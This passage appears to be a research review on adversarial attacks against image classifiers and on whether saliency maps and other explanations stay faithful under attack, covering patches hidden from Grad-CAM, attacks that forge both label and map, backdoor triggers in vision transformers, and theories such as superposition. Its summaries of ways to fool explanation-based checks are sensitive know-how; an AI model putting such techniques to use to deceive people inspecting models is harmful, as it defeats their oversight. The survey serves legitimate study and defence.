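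The researchers tested the masks on 4,000 attacked ImageNet photographs. Masking restored the original labels at every attack strength, while the results for other methods dropped sharply even at the weakest, a change of about 4/255. The researchers also measured how strongly the class score depended on the pixels that each method ranked highest, on a scale where 1 is best. At the weakest attack, the new method scored 0.94, the next best (SmoothGrad) scored 0.18 and plain gradients scored 0.03. With an adversarially trained network, tested on a subset of ImageNet, the existing methods scored between 0.35 and 0.58 and the new method scored 0.78. The poor maps therefore seem to be partly due to the ordinary network.

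However, the search works for any class the user names. Lim and colleagues took 400 small images from one class, along with attacked versions, and searched for masks for each of ten classes. The network gave the masked images the requested label with nearly full confidence every time. The researchers say this shows that their method can extract an explanation as long as the image contains relevant evidence. But if the method can produce any label from any image, producing the original label doesn't show that it has identified what the label was before the attack. Searching for a mask that produces a chosen label also somewhat resembles an adversarial attack.

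### Patches that escape the map

The attackers discussed so far wanted only a wrong label. Subramanya and colleagues also designed patches to cause a wrong label while receiving as little Grad-CAM heat as possible. They tested these patches on three standard networks and on GAIN, a version of VGG19 whose developers had used outlines of objects in training to make its Grad-CAM maps more accurate.

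| Network | Heat inside ordinary patch | Heat inside modified patch | Ordinary patch forces chosen label | Modified patch forces chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 76.26% | 6.80% | 99.98% | 77.88% |
| ResNet-34 | 61.9% | 8.2% | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 71.3% | 5.3% | 99.9% | 93.6% |
| GAIN | 37.90% | 3.2% | 94.34% | 94.70% |

A perfectly even map would put 8.2% of its heat inside the patch, and none of the modified patches received more than that. The second aim made it harder to get the standard networks, especially VGG19, to output a particular label. It did not weaken the attack when any wrong label would do. On VGG19, the heat inside the patch fell from 50.87% to 2.61%, and fewer than one image in a thousand kept its original label with either kind of patch. GAIN's extra training gave no protection.

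Subramanya and colleagues argue that the cause of the wrong label must lie in the patch, so a map that doesn't highlight the patch isn't showing that cause. Whether this follows depends on what the heatmap values are supposed to represent.

Grad-CAM stretches its coarse grid over the photograph, but each unit in the grid responds to a large part of the image. In VGG19, the filters and pooling steps give each unit in the last convolutional layer a window 252 pixels wide, which is wider than the 224-pixel photograph. Pixels near the middle of the window usually have more influence, but a unit positioned over the bulldog's chest can still respond to a pattern in the corner. If the patch activates "soccer ball" features there, heat over the dog correctly shows where the layer is active but wrongly suggests that the dog's pixels caused the activation.

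The experiments don't measure how often this happens, but it is one way a patch could satisfy both aims. Grad-CAM would then have calculated its map correctly, and the mistake would be treating the hot area of the photograph as the pixels responsible. People normally use these heatmaps this way, so the result is still a serious problem for them.

A method that works directly on the pixels doesn't have this weakness. Bansal and colleagues also tested Occluding Patch, a sliding-square method. On GAIN, it put 80.44% of its heat inside the ordinary patch and 31.59% inside the patch designed to escape Grad-CAM. The second figure is much lower but still nearly four times the patch's share of the image, so anyone who checked both maps would have had good reason to look at the corner.

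The small size of the black square may explain part of the drop. Subramanya and colleagues describe the method as using a square 11 pixels wide, while their patches are 64 pixels wide. Covering so little of the patch may leave enough of the pattern visible to keep the score high. Similarly, Bansal and colleagues got blank maps when they used small squares on a large tennis ball.

### Choosing the label and the map separately

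Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, changed the whole image slightly, with the aim of producing both a chosen wrong label and a chosen map. They attacked two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs that each network had labelled correctly. They paired each network with four explanation methods:

- gradient saliency;
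- CAM, a forerunner of Grad-CAM;
- MASK, which searches for a small area that lowers the class score when noise replaces it;
- RTS, a second network that developers train to produce maps directly.

In the main experiment, the chosen map was the one for the clean photograph. The attacks forced the chosen label on 96% to 100% of the images, with an average confidence of at least 0.98. The overlap between the clean and attacked maps is the area that both mark divided by the area that either marks. It rose from 0.21 with an ordinary attack to 0.65 with the new attack for MASK, and from 0.29 to 0.93 for RTS. Gradient saliency had the lowest overlap of the four methods under the new attack, but it was still above 0.5, the study's threshold for a plausible map.

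The low overlaps for ordinary attacks are hard to reconcile with Gu and Tresp's finding that clean and attacked maps look the same. The two teams used different networks and mostly different explanation methods, which may explain the discrepancy. For gradient saliency, Zhang and colleagues found that the maps from ordinary attacks differed relatively little from those from the new attack.

They repeated the experiment with a network that had won a competition for diagnosing skin lesions. It sorts photographs into seven conditions with a weighted accuracy of 82.27%. The overlap with the clean map was above 0.62 for all four methods, and the researchers couldn't see a difference between the maps in their examples. A dermatologist who used the maps to check that the network relied on the lesion would have seen no sign that a diagnosis was false.

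The researchers suggest that the attacks work because the explanation only partly describes the network's behaviour, so an attacker can manipulate the prediction and the explanation separately. To test this, they chose the target maps at random. Some marked a rectangle or circle at a random position, and others came from a photograph of an unrelated class. The attacks still forced the wrong label at least 99% of the time, and the resulting maps were much closer to their random targets than to the clean maps, though the difference was smaller for gradient saliency.

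The attack may really have made the label depend on the pixels inside the random rectangle, since small changes all over an image can alter which parts matter to the network. The map would then be right. If that were the whole explanation, other explanation methods should also show the new dependence. Zhang and colleagues didn't run this check with the random shapes, but they compared explanation methods on the attacks designed to reproduce the clean map. The figures below are the average differences between the clean and attacked maps on ResNet-50, where 0 means identical.

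| Map compared | Ordinary attack | Attack on gradient saliency | Attack on CAM | Attack on MASK | Attack on RTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| MASK | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 |

An attack that kept one method's map close to the original usually disturbed the other methods' maps about as much as an ordinary attack did. The attack on MASK, however, disturbed the RTS map far more than an ordinary attack did. Attacks on CAM transferred best, reducing the difference between the original and attacked maps from 0.22 to 0.13 for RTS and from 0.28 to 0.18 for MASK. This resembles the partial transfer from Grad-CAM to Occluding Patch.

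Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to each method capturing only one aspect of the network. Gradient saliency uses only the gradient, CAM uses one late layer, and MASK uses only the inputs and outputs. Once trained, RTS does not use the classifier at all. An attacker can therefore treat it almost as an unrelated network, which fits the experiment's results, where RTS was the easiest method to attack, with an overlap of 0.93.

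They also prove a limit on the attack for Integrated Gradients when the clean picture is the baseline. By the sum rule, the sizes of the attributions must add up to at least the change in the class score, so an attacker can't change the score a lot while keeping that total near zero. This offers limited protection because the total can be spread evenly over many pixels. In the linear illustration, the sizes add up to 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2, exactly the change in the score, but no pixel stands out.

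Since attacks transfer poorly between explanation methods, an obvious defence is to use several. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that the methods often disagree even without an attack, and that an attacker who knows which ones are in use can try to fool them all.

As a defence, they tested a form of adversarial training for the explainer, retraining RTS with an extra reward for producing different maps for a clean picture and its attacked version. The attack then failed to reproduce the clean map, while maps for clean pictures stayed almost the same. This only works for explainers that learn from data, as RTS does. The training also rewards any difference between the two maps, whether or not the new map marks what caused the wrong label. The retrained explainer may therefore help detect attacks without being better at showing what caused the label.

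### Vision transformers and other newer models

These older results concern convolutional networks. Many newer vision models are transformers, which cut an image into small squares and let each square draw information from all the others. Attention weights determine how much each square draws from each of the others, and several explanation methods use these weights to make a map.

The simplest attention-based method is attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to trace how information from each square of the image moves through the network. *Protego* (2025), a paper on detecting attacks, notes that the result doesn't depend on which class the user asks about. It therefore can't show why a model chose "soccer ball" over "French bulldog". Other versions add gradients to make the map specific to a class.

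Maps for transformers may work better than older maps when the attacker ignores the explanation. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) describes ordinary adversarial patches as drawing a transformer's attention away from the true object, which should make the patches visible in an attention-based map. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022) tested maps on models that an attacker had tampered with during training so that pasting a small trigger into a picture produced a wrong label. The maps clearly highlighted the trigger for transformers but not for convolutional networks. Covering the part of the picture where the map was brightest also made the attack on the transformers succeed less often, which is good evidence that the map had marked the cause of the wrong label.

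That advantage may not survive an attacker who also targets the map. *Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four families of vision transformers: ViT, DeiT, Swin and T2T-ViT. The attack aimed to change the label while leaving the map unchanged, using two explanation methods made for transformers. It succeeded every time, whether the attacker had full access to the model or could only send it queries. The models' confidence in the wrong label reached 98% with full access and 76% with queries, and the maps stayed close to those of the clean images. The attack also succeeded against four transformer models reached through public-facing interfaces of the kind companies deploy.

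The gap between predictor and explainer therefore persists after the change of architecture. However, this attack spreads its changes over the whole image, so a map that still marks the object could be partly right, as in the linear illustration. In the backdoor experiment, the cause was known and confined to one place, but the attacker did not try to hide it from the map. A closer equivalent of the patches hidden from Grad-CAM would need a known, localized cause that the attacker also tried to hide.

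Attacks on text can achieve the same two aims. In *AdvChar*, Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues (2025) tested an attack on seven text classifiers and three explanation methods. Changing an average of two characters per input sharply reduced the classifiers' accuracy while keeping the explanations similar to the original ones.

Older explanation methods can also be a poor fit for newer models even without an attack. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, whose attack leaves the label unchanged, tested several maps on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Methods designed for convolutional networks tended to give diffuse maps on both clean and attacked images. The researchers built the attack against CLIP's own similarity maps, and it also shifted the maps of three other methods. This is more transfer than Zhang and colleagues found, but disturbing a second map is easier than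 making it match a chosen one, especially if the map was already vague.

In some newer models, too, the cause of an error lies in more than one place. In *Adversarial Attention Deficit*, Alam and colleagues (2025) attacked deformable vision transformers, which learn to attend to a few selected points instead of the whole image. One patch redirects the model's attention to a second patch, which contains the pattern that causes the error. The attack reduced the models' average precision at detecting objects to 0% on a standard dataset. A map that marked only the second patch would not show why the model was attending to it.

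A map can also mark areas unrelated to the attack along with the right one. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) looks for adversarial patches in the camera images of robots. Its system scores how well the image agrees with the robot's sensor readings of its own position, and uses an averaged gradient to find the pixels responsible for a mismatch. Both the patch and the real robot get high attributions because both strongly affect the score. The system therefore uses the position readings to work out where the robot should appear and removes that area from the map. An ordinary image classifier has no second sensor to locate the real object in this way.

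## Whether a wrong label has a valid explanation

Whether a wrong label has a valid explanation depends on the kind of explanation. Maps often fail on attacked images, but this does not mean that every kind of explanation must fail.

A wrong label always has a causal account. The network computed "soccer ball" from the bulldog photograph, and anyone with the weights can repeat the calculation. A list of every step would be complete and faithful, but far too long to be useful. A shorter account is that the patch in the corner caused the wrong label, since putting the original pixels back restores the label "French bulldog".

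A wrong label has no justification, because it is false. At most, the picture can contain misleading evidence for it. For example, a wax apple gives a shopper decent evidence that it is an apple, but that evidence is worthless once the shopper learns it is wax. An attacker might put similarly misleading evidence into a photograph, though researchers disagree about how often attackers do this.

The difference between the two kinds of explanation also matters in law. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) reports broad agreement that EU data protection law requires automated decisions to be justifiable. On that view, a bank must give a rejected applicant grounds that the applicant can challenge, and a correct account of which numbers lowered the score may not include such grounds.

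People who ask for an explanation may also want a reason they could recognise, meaning something in the picture that a person could see, or learn to see, and connect with soccer balls. Only experiments can settle whether an attacked picture contains such a thing. In 2019, Zhou and Firestone showed people several kinds of adversarial images and asked them to pick from a list the label a computer would give. People did well above chance, so some attacked images contain something that people can connect with the wrong label, although guessing a computer's label is easier than finding it reasonable.

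### Explainers take the label for granted

A post-hoc method can't reject the label it is given to explain, whereas a person asked why a picture shows a soccer ball can answer that it doesn't. Bordt and colleagues write an explanation as *E*(*x*, *y*), where *x* is the input and *y* is the model's decision. The method describes a connection between the two without checking whether the decision is correct.

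The user can apply an attribution formula to any class score, and the formula does not include the picture's true class. Some methods follow a sum rule, which requires the attributions to add up to the score, usually measured against a baseline. Meeting this rule does not show that the label is right, because the score itself may be misleadingly high. Many programs also rescale each attribution map so that its largest value gets the brightest colour, which can make the map for a very low score look as vivid as the map for the winning class.

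Counterfactual explanations have a similar problem. They look for the closest input that would have received a different decision, such as the same loan applicant with an income 10,000 euros higher. An attacker likewise looks for the closest picture that receives a different label. Browne and Swift, in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that the two procedures are formally equivalent. They argue that only the counterfactual seems to explain the decision because its changes are meaningful to people, as a change in income is and a slightly redder pixel in the background of a photograph is not.

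If they are right, a wrong label has a recognisable reason only when the altered pixels form something the network responds to systematically and someone can say what it is. There are several rival accounts of what the network responds to.

### Real patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that attacks exploit real information about the wrong class. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, written as *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the class:

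average of *y* × *f*(*x*) > 0

A useful feature is also robust if it remains useful when an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to every image:

average of min over δ of *y* × *f*(*x* + δ) > 0

A dog's ears are useful and robust features for a classifier. A faint texture slightly more common in photographs of dogs may be useful without being robust, because an attacker can add or erase it with changes people can't see. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor relying on the ears over the texture.

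To test whether networks really use such features, the researchers trained a network on pictures that all seemed to have the wrong labels. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the 50,000 training images.
2. They chose a target class for each training image. In one version the choice was random. In the other it was always the next class in the list, so every bird got the target "cat".
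3. They altered each image slightly to make the network give it the target label. The limit on the change was a Euclidean distance of 0.5. Spread evenly, that is about 2.3 steps on the 0 to 255 scale for each colour value.
4. They replaced each image's true label with its target. The new training set now contained what looked like birds labelled "cat".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and labels alone.
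6. They tested the new network on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

They repeated the experiment with ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad groups, such as dogs and insects. The table shows the accuracy on unaltered test photographs.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
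| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most important result is in the last row, where every training picture labelled "cat" shows a bird. A network that had learned from what people can see would also label birds "cat" in the test and get nearly everything wrong. Random guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10. The network got 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also helps to identify cats in ordinary photographs.

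Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the brittle features from the training data. They started with an adversarially trained network, which should rely mostly on robust features. For each training image, they picked another image at random and changed it until the robust network's last feature layer responded to it as it did to the training image. Changing the data alone made a new network somewhat robust. After ordinary training on the resulting images, it was 85.4% accurate on clean test images and 21.9% accurate under attack at the 0.5 limit. Under the same attack, ordinary training on the original images gave 0% accuracy, and adversarial training gave 70.9%.

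On this account, an attack misleads the network the way the wax apple misleads a person. The attacker adds a pattern that is good evidence of a cat in ordinary photographs, and the network responds to it as it normally would. A valid causal explanation would include the pattern and how well it usually predicts cats. But it wouldn't justify the label, since the pattern is there only because the attacker added it.

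Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such features, we can't expect explanations that are both faithful and meaningful to people. They also warn that methods designed to give readable explanations may hide features the model uses. The warning seems right, but the conclusion may be too pessimistic. People can't see ultraviolet light, yet they can measure it and describe what it does. The experiment shows that people don't notice the patterns in a photograph, but someone might still find a way to describe them.

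### Attacks that exploit mere errors

In 2019 the online journal *Distill* published a set of replies to the paper, two of which question what the second network had learned from. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the tiny alterations also contained faint traces of features that people can see. Goh trained a simple classifier on the relabelled images using only ten features known to be robust. With random targets, it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs, so visible features could explain a fair part of the 63.3%. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which matches the ImageNet result instead.) With the next class as the target, the classifier reached only 6.8%, which is below chance, so this objection does not undermine the 43.7% result.

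*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even if nobody alters the images. Wallace trained a network briefly, to about 63% accuracy, had it label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 it labelled wrongly. A new network trained only on these images, with their wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the test photographs. In another experiment, a network that recognised handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A second network trained on the clothing and these labels recognised 91% of real digits.

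Wallace concludes that the first network's labels leak information about what it has learned, even without the adversarial alterations. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, who wrote the original paper, accept that features pass from one network to the other and say this is their own hypothesis. If the alterations had used only patterns that are useless on ordinary photographs, the second network would have learned nothing useful from them.

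That reply depends on whether attacks with useless patterns exist and behave differently. Nakkiran (2019) created such attacks in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. They are designed to fool one network while ten others, trained on the same images from different random starting weights, still give the correct label. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the next class as the target. The limit on the alterations was five times as large as in the original experiment, so the figures for the ordinary attack aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

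| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network it targets | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Also fools a newly trained network | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Accuracy on true labels after training on the altered images | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Agreement with the shifted labels (birds as "cat") | 27.3% | 70.8% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's images learned to call birds "cat", as a person would have. It learned nothing about cats from the alterations, which had exploited errors specific to the first network.

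Nakkiran also showed how such errors can arise. The task was to tell nearly all-black images from nearly all-white ones, with some pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can solve this perfectly and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But after a deep network had trained until it memorised the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 per pixel made it misclassify almost every test image. The same network was robust after one pass through the training data. These images contain no subtle pattern for an attacker to exploit, so the weakness came from memorising the wrong labels.

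Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never denied that adversarial examples can be bugs. They claimed that fixing the bugs won't be enough, because attackers can still use the brittle but useful features. Both sides therefore accept that both kinds of attack exist, and how common each one is remains an open question.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, propose a way to measure how much an attack on one network also affects copies of it. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different starting weights and average their outputs. Then they measure how far the attack moves that average and divide by the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes. A result near 0 means the attack hardly affects the copies, so it exploits an error in one network. A result near 1 means the copies respond as if the image had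 really changed class.

On CIFAR-10, many of the weakest successful attacks exploited errors, while stronger ones mostly used shared patterns. The two kinds also differed when the researchers flipped, cropped, slightly rotated or recoloured the attacked images. With ordinary attacks, 95.1% kept the attacker's label. With attacks built like Nakkiran's, only 3.9% did, and 85.7% went back to the correct label. Crawford and colleagues think most attacks lie on a spectrum between the two.

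When an attack exploits an error in one network, the cause of the wrong label lies in that network's weights and how training produced them. The picture contains no evidence of a cat, even misleading evidence, so there is no reason for the label that a person could recognise. Two altered copies of the same bird photograph could both get the label "cat", one because of a pattern that usually accompanies cats and the other because of an error peculiar to the network. Their explanation maps might look much the same.

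### Patterns that the network creates

Some patterns may also be neither information in the photographs nor one network's mistakes. A 2020 proposal from the philosophy of science is that at least some of these are artefacts, which are patterns that an instrument reliably creates when it interacts with the world, like lens flare in a photograph. Artefacts can be both informative and misleading. For example, a train's horn seems to change pitch as it passes. Listeners who don't know about the Doppler effect will think the horn itself has changed, but those who do can use the shift to estimate the train's speed.

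The Gibbs phenomenon in mathematics is a closer parallel. A sum of smooth waves that approximates a signal with a sudden jump overshoots near the jump, however many waves it includes. The overshoot correctly shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there. A deep network also transforms its input many times, and these transformations could create patterns that help it recognise cats but aren't simply present in the photographs.

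The relabelling experiment doesn't exclude this possibility. The second network could have learned from the altered images because networks of its kind create the same artefacts. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on their relabelled images, but all five were image-recognition networks with much in common. Crawford and colleagues' measure uses copies of a single architecture, so it would count any artefact of that architecture as a pattern in the data. Training very different kinds of models on the same photographs would help distinguish the two, since a pattern that appears in all of them is less likely to be an artefact. Researchers could also vary one design choice at a time to see which patterns each choice produces. They have done this for image generators, whose early pictures contained faint checkerboards. They traced the checkerboards to an interaction between the generators'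 settings and the data, and changing the method reduced them.

If adversarial patterns are artefacts, an explanation is incomplete when it shows only that the network found a pattern that usually accompanies cats. It also has to cover why such networks produce that pattern when they process cats, and how the attacker produced it without one. With a theory that covered both, users could decide when to rely on the pattern and when to ignore it, as they can with the Doppler effect. However, the proposal is mainly a call for such a theory. Artefacts are also hard to define, because the same overshoot may be a nuisance to an engineer measuring the voltage of a heartbeat and useful to one measuring its timing.

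### Features that share the same space

Superposition could supply part of that theory. Many researchers think that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its internal values, and that it can store more features than that space has dimensions. The directions then can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature also slightly changes the readings of others. If **v**ⱼ is the direction for feature *j* and *aᵢ* is how active feature *i* is, the reading for feature *j* is

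*aⱼ* + Σ over *i* ≠ *j* of *aᵢ* × (**v**ⱼ · **v**ᵢ)

The second part is interference. Suppose three features lie in a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a dot product of −0.5. An attacker who lowers the second and third features by 1 each raises the reading for the first by 2 × 0.5 = 1 without changing the first feature. On ordinary inputs, few features are active at once and interference stays small, but an attacker can choose combinations that never occur naturally.

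*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that in very small networks, vulnerability to attack rises with the number of features per dimension. It left open how far this explains attacks on real networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) make the stronger claim that superposition is a major cause and may be the main one. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 internal units and then reconstruct them. When each feature was active less often, the networks represented more features and attacks generally did more damage. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension.

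Nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure for ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier. They trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features in a large dictionary. Reconstruction should be harder when the layer has more features in superposition. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained versions more accurately, and Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of a cause other than less superposition.

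The account of Ilyas and colleagues suggests that adversarial training could reduce superposition by making a network drop its brittle features, which would leave fewer features to rebuild. The network would then be robust because the brittle features had gone, rather than because the remaining ones interfered less. Gorton and Lewis found that a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage of ResNet-18 as clean images did. That fits the idea that attacks combine many unrelated features, although a weaker attack raised the number by only 2%.

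Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, use the theory to predict what attacks look like. In a simple linear network, the change that best raises class *k* over class *j* is proportional to

**W**ᵀ(**w**ₖ − **w**ⱼ)

where **W** turns the input into internal values, and **w**ₖ and **w**ⱼ are the directions from which the network reads the two class scores. Real attacks on these networks matched the prediction closely, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. This is weaker evidence than it looks. The formula is just the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and the attack follows a gradient anyway, with or without superposition.

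Their control experiment is more convincing. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Any change that altered the label also altered the true class, which in this artificial task depends on simple sums of the inputs. Superposition could also explain why attacks made for one network can work on another. They did so 5% of the time when the networks' features were arranged differently, and 98% of the time when the training data had forced nearly the same arrangement.

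Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and restricted the layer before the class scores to a few dimensions. In one example, an attack that turned "truck" into "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the arrangement of the class directions. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. The two-dimensional network was also much less accurate, at 58.7% compared with 89.3%. Interference between classes therefore explains little about attacks on the better CIFAR-10 network. It may matter more for ImageNet, where ResNet-18 computes 1,000 class scores from 512 dimensions, and features in earlier layers may also interfere. The researchers say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

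Under superposition, a person could follow a causal account of the "car" label but would be unlikely to find in it a recognisable reason to say "car". A correct account would have to mention horses and ships, and it would list many small changes whose only connection to cars is that the network stores them in overlapping directions.

The relabelling experiment doesn't distinguish this account from that of Ilyas and colleagues. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the second network learned about real cats because the attacks activated interfering combinations of useful features. Most of this evidence also comes from faint changes spread over whole images, so it doesn't show which account fits a visible patch like the one on the bulldog photograph.

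### No unique reason

Even a complete theory of what networks respond to might not give each label a single correct explanation. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated function generally has no "true internal reason" for a decision, and that even experts who examined it couldn't find one. Their evidence includes four explanations of a single prediction that a model made from 12 facts about a person. One version of SHAP gave a large role to the first fact, while DiCE, a method that uses counterfactuals, ranked the ninth fact highest. Each method depends on plausible choices, such as whether to examine small changes to the input or compare the person with a reference group.

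The weights and the input determine every intermediate value in the classifier's calculation, but no summary of those values is uniquely correct. People have to choose how to compress thousands or millions of values into something they can read, and different choices suit different questions.

Some summaries are still better than others. In the small model where either of two features is enough for a high score, neither feature is the one true reason when both are present. An explanation could defensibly name the first, name the second or divide the credit equally. But it would be false to say that the model needed both, or that a third feature, which the model ignores, contributed to the score.

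Explanations for the bulldog photograph can be checked in a similar way. Maps with different baselines can differ and still be correct. But it is wrong to say that the dog's ears changed the label from "French bulldog" to "soccer ball", because the ears were the same when the network gave the correct label. Some explanations come with a proof that the features they name guarantee the label, though one label can have several such explanations.

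An explanation can be tested once it is clear what question it answers. To test a claim about what changed the label, an experimenter can undo the change and see whether the old label returns. To test a claim about a hidden pattern, they can add the pattern to new photographs or try it on other networks, as Nakkiran and Crawford and colleagues did. An explanation that correctly predicts the results is better than one that doesn't, even if a third explanation does equally well. Passing these tests wouldn't make the label correct, so some schemes instead require evidence that should be unavailable for a wrong label.

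Bordt and colleagues' argument is strongest when the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. This is the situation they mainly have in mind, and it is what "adversarial" means in their title. They accept that post-hoc explanations can help a developer fix a model. But a bank that expects a rejected applicant to sue can choose the most convenient of several explanations that all pass the tests. A regulator could limit that choice by specifying the method, its settings and the reference group in advance. The bank would still train the model, though, and Bordt and colleagues point out that the exact shape of the model's decision boundary also affects the explanations.

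## How explanations can be changed while the label stays the same

Even if a regulator fixes the explanation method in advance, the explanation depends on the input and the model. Someone who alters either one can change the explanation without changing the label. Zhang and colleagues' attacks controlled both the label and the explanation. When only the explanation changes, the label can be correct throughout, in which case any failure lies in the explanation. The label and the explanation therefore need separate checks.

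### Boundaries and slopes

A label depends on which side of a boundary the input lies. A gradient map depends on the slope of the score at that exact point, and the slope can change sharply where the score barely moves. Suppose a score depends on a single pixel with value *x*:

*f*(*x*) = *x* + 0.01 sin(1000*x*)

The label is "object" whenever the score is positive. At *x* = 0.5027 the score is 0.5032 and the slope is 11. At *x* = 0.5058 the score is 0.5058 and the slope is −9. Both slopes are correct, and the label is just as secure at the second point, but the pixel's attribution has gone from strongly positive to strongly negative.

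Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 would hardly change here, because the sum rule ties the attribution to the score. But with many pixels, the rule fixes only the total attribution, so an attacker can still move attribution from one pixel to another.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network labelled correctly, changing each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The labels stayed the same, but the explanation maps from gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT changed a great deal. In one example, the label stayed "trailer truck" while the map's bright area moved from the truck to a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

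Even random noise changed the rankings. When the researchers randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 8 steps, an average of fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. That is still far more than the roughly 2% that two unrelated rankings would share, and the overall shape of the maps mostly survived. A changed ranking is therefore weak evidence that anyone has attacked the picture.

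Explanations that use training examples were fragile too. Ghorbani and colleagues trained a network to tell roses from sunflowers and used influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affected a prediction. After an attack of the same size, on average only two of the five most influential images were still in the top five. For one sunflower, the network became more confident in the correct label, but the most influential images changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses.

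For a small change δ to the input, the gradient changes by roughly *H*δ, where *H* is the Hessian, the table of the score's second derivatives. A linear model has a Hessian of zero, so its gradient map can't change. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the effect grows with the number of inputs, using a model with a single non-linear unit, *S* = *g*(**w** · *x*). Each attribution changes by the fraction

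(**w** · δ) × *g″* / *g′*

and **w** · δ can become large when many pixels each move slightly. This fraction is the same for every pixel, however, so the relative attributions don't change at all. For the map to change shape, the network needs at least two units with different weights that respond differently to the attack. Better support for the argument comes from their tests on CIFAR-10, whose smaller images were less fragile than ImageNet's.

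### Curvature and smoothing

An attacker can also aim for a particular explanation map. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, took pairs of ImageNet photographs and altered one in each pair to make its map resemble the other's. They did this for 100 images with each of six explanation methods on VGG-16. Every label stayed the same, the network's output barely changed, and the new maps closely resembled their targets. They also produced a map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated".

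Their theory concerns the surface of all inputs that get the same score. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so it turns quickly wherever the surface bends sharply. If *p* and *q* are two nearby inputs on the surface and *n* is the gradient scaled to length 1, then

‖*n*(*p*) − *n*(*q*)‖ ≤ λ × *d*(*p*, *q*) ≤ β*C* × *d*(*p*, *q*)

Here λ is the largest curvature in the area, *d* is the length of the shortest route along the surface between the inputs, and *C* depends on the weights. If the surface is folded, the route between two pictures that look identical can be much longer than the straight line between them.

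The number β describes how sharply the network's units bend. Most image networks use units that output max(0, *z*), which has a kink at zero. Dombrowski and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve:

(1/β) × log(1 + *e*^(β*z*))

As β grows, this curve approaches the kinked version and the bound becomes useless. With β near 1, the curve bends gradually enough to limit how much the gradient can change direction. For manipulated images, maps computed with the smoother units were close to the original map. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were also less effective. SmoothGrad's averaging gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 times as many passes through the network.

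A smoothed map explains a slightly different network from the one that produces the label, which still has its kinks. The map may suit a user who wants to know which regions matter across similar pictures. It is less suitable if the label depends on fine detail, as it may after an attack.

### Could the new map be right?

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility of the explanations to the network, not to the explanation methods. A gradient map is supposed to measure the network's sensitivity at one input, and it does so correctly both before and after the attack.

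The altered picture may even contain new evidence for the same label. If networks use faint patterns that people can't see, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, the attacker may have put a "trailer truck" pattern in the cloud. The map would then correctly mark the cloud, and a person who called it wrong would be judging its plausibility rather than its faithfulness.

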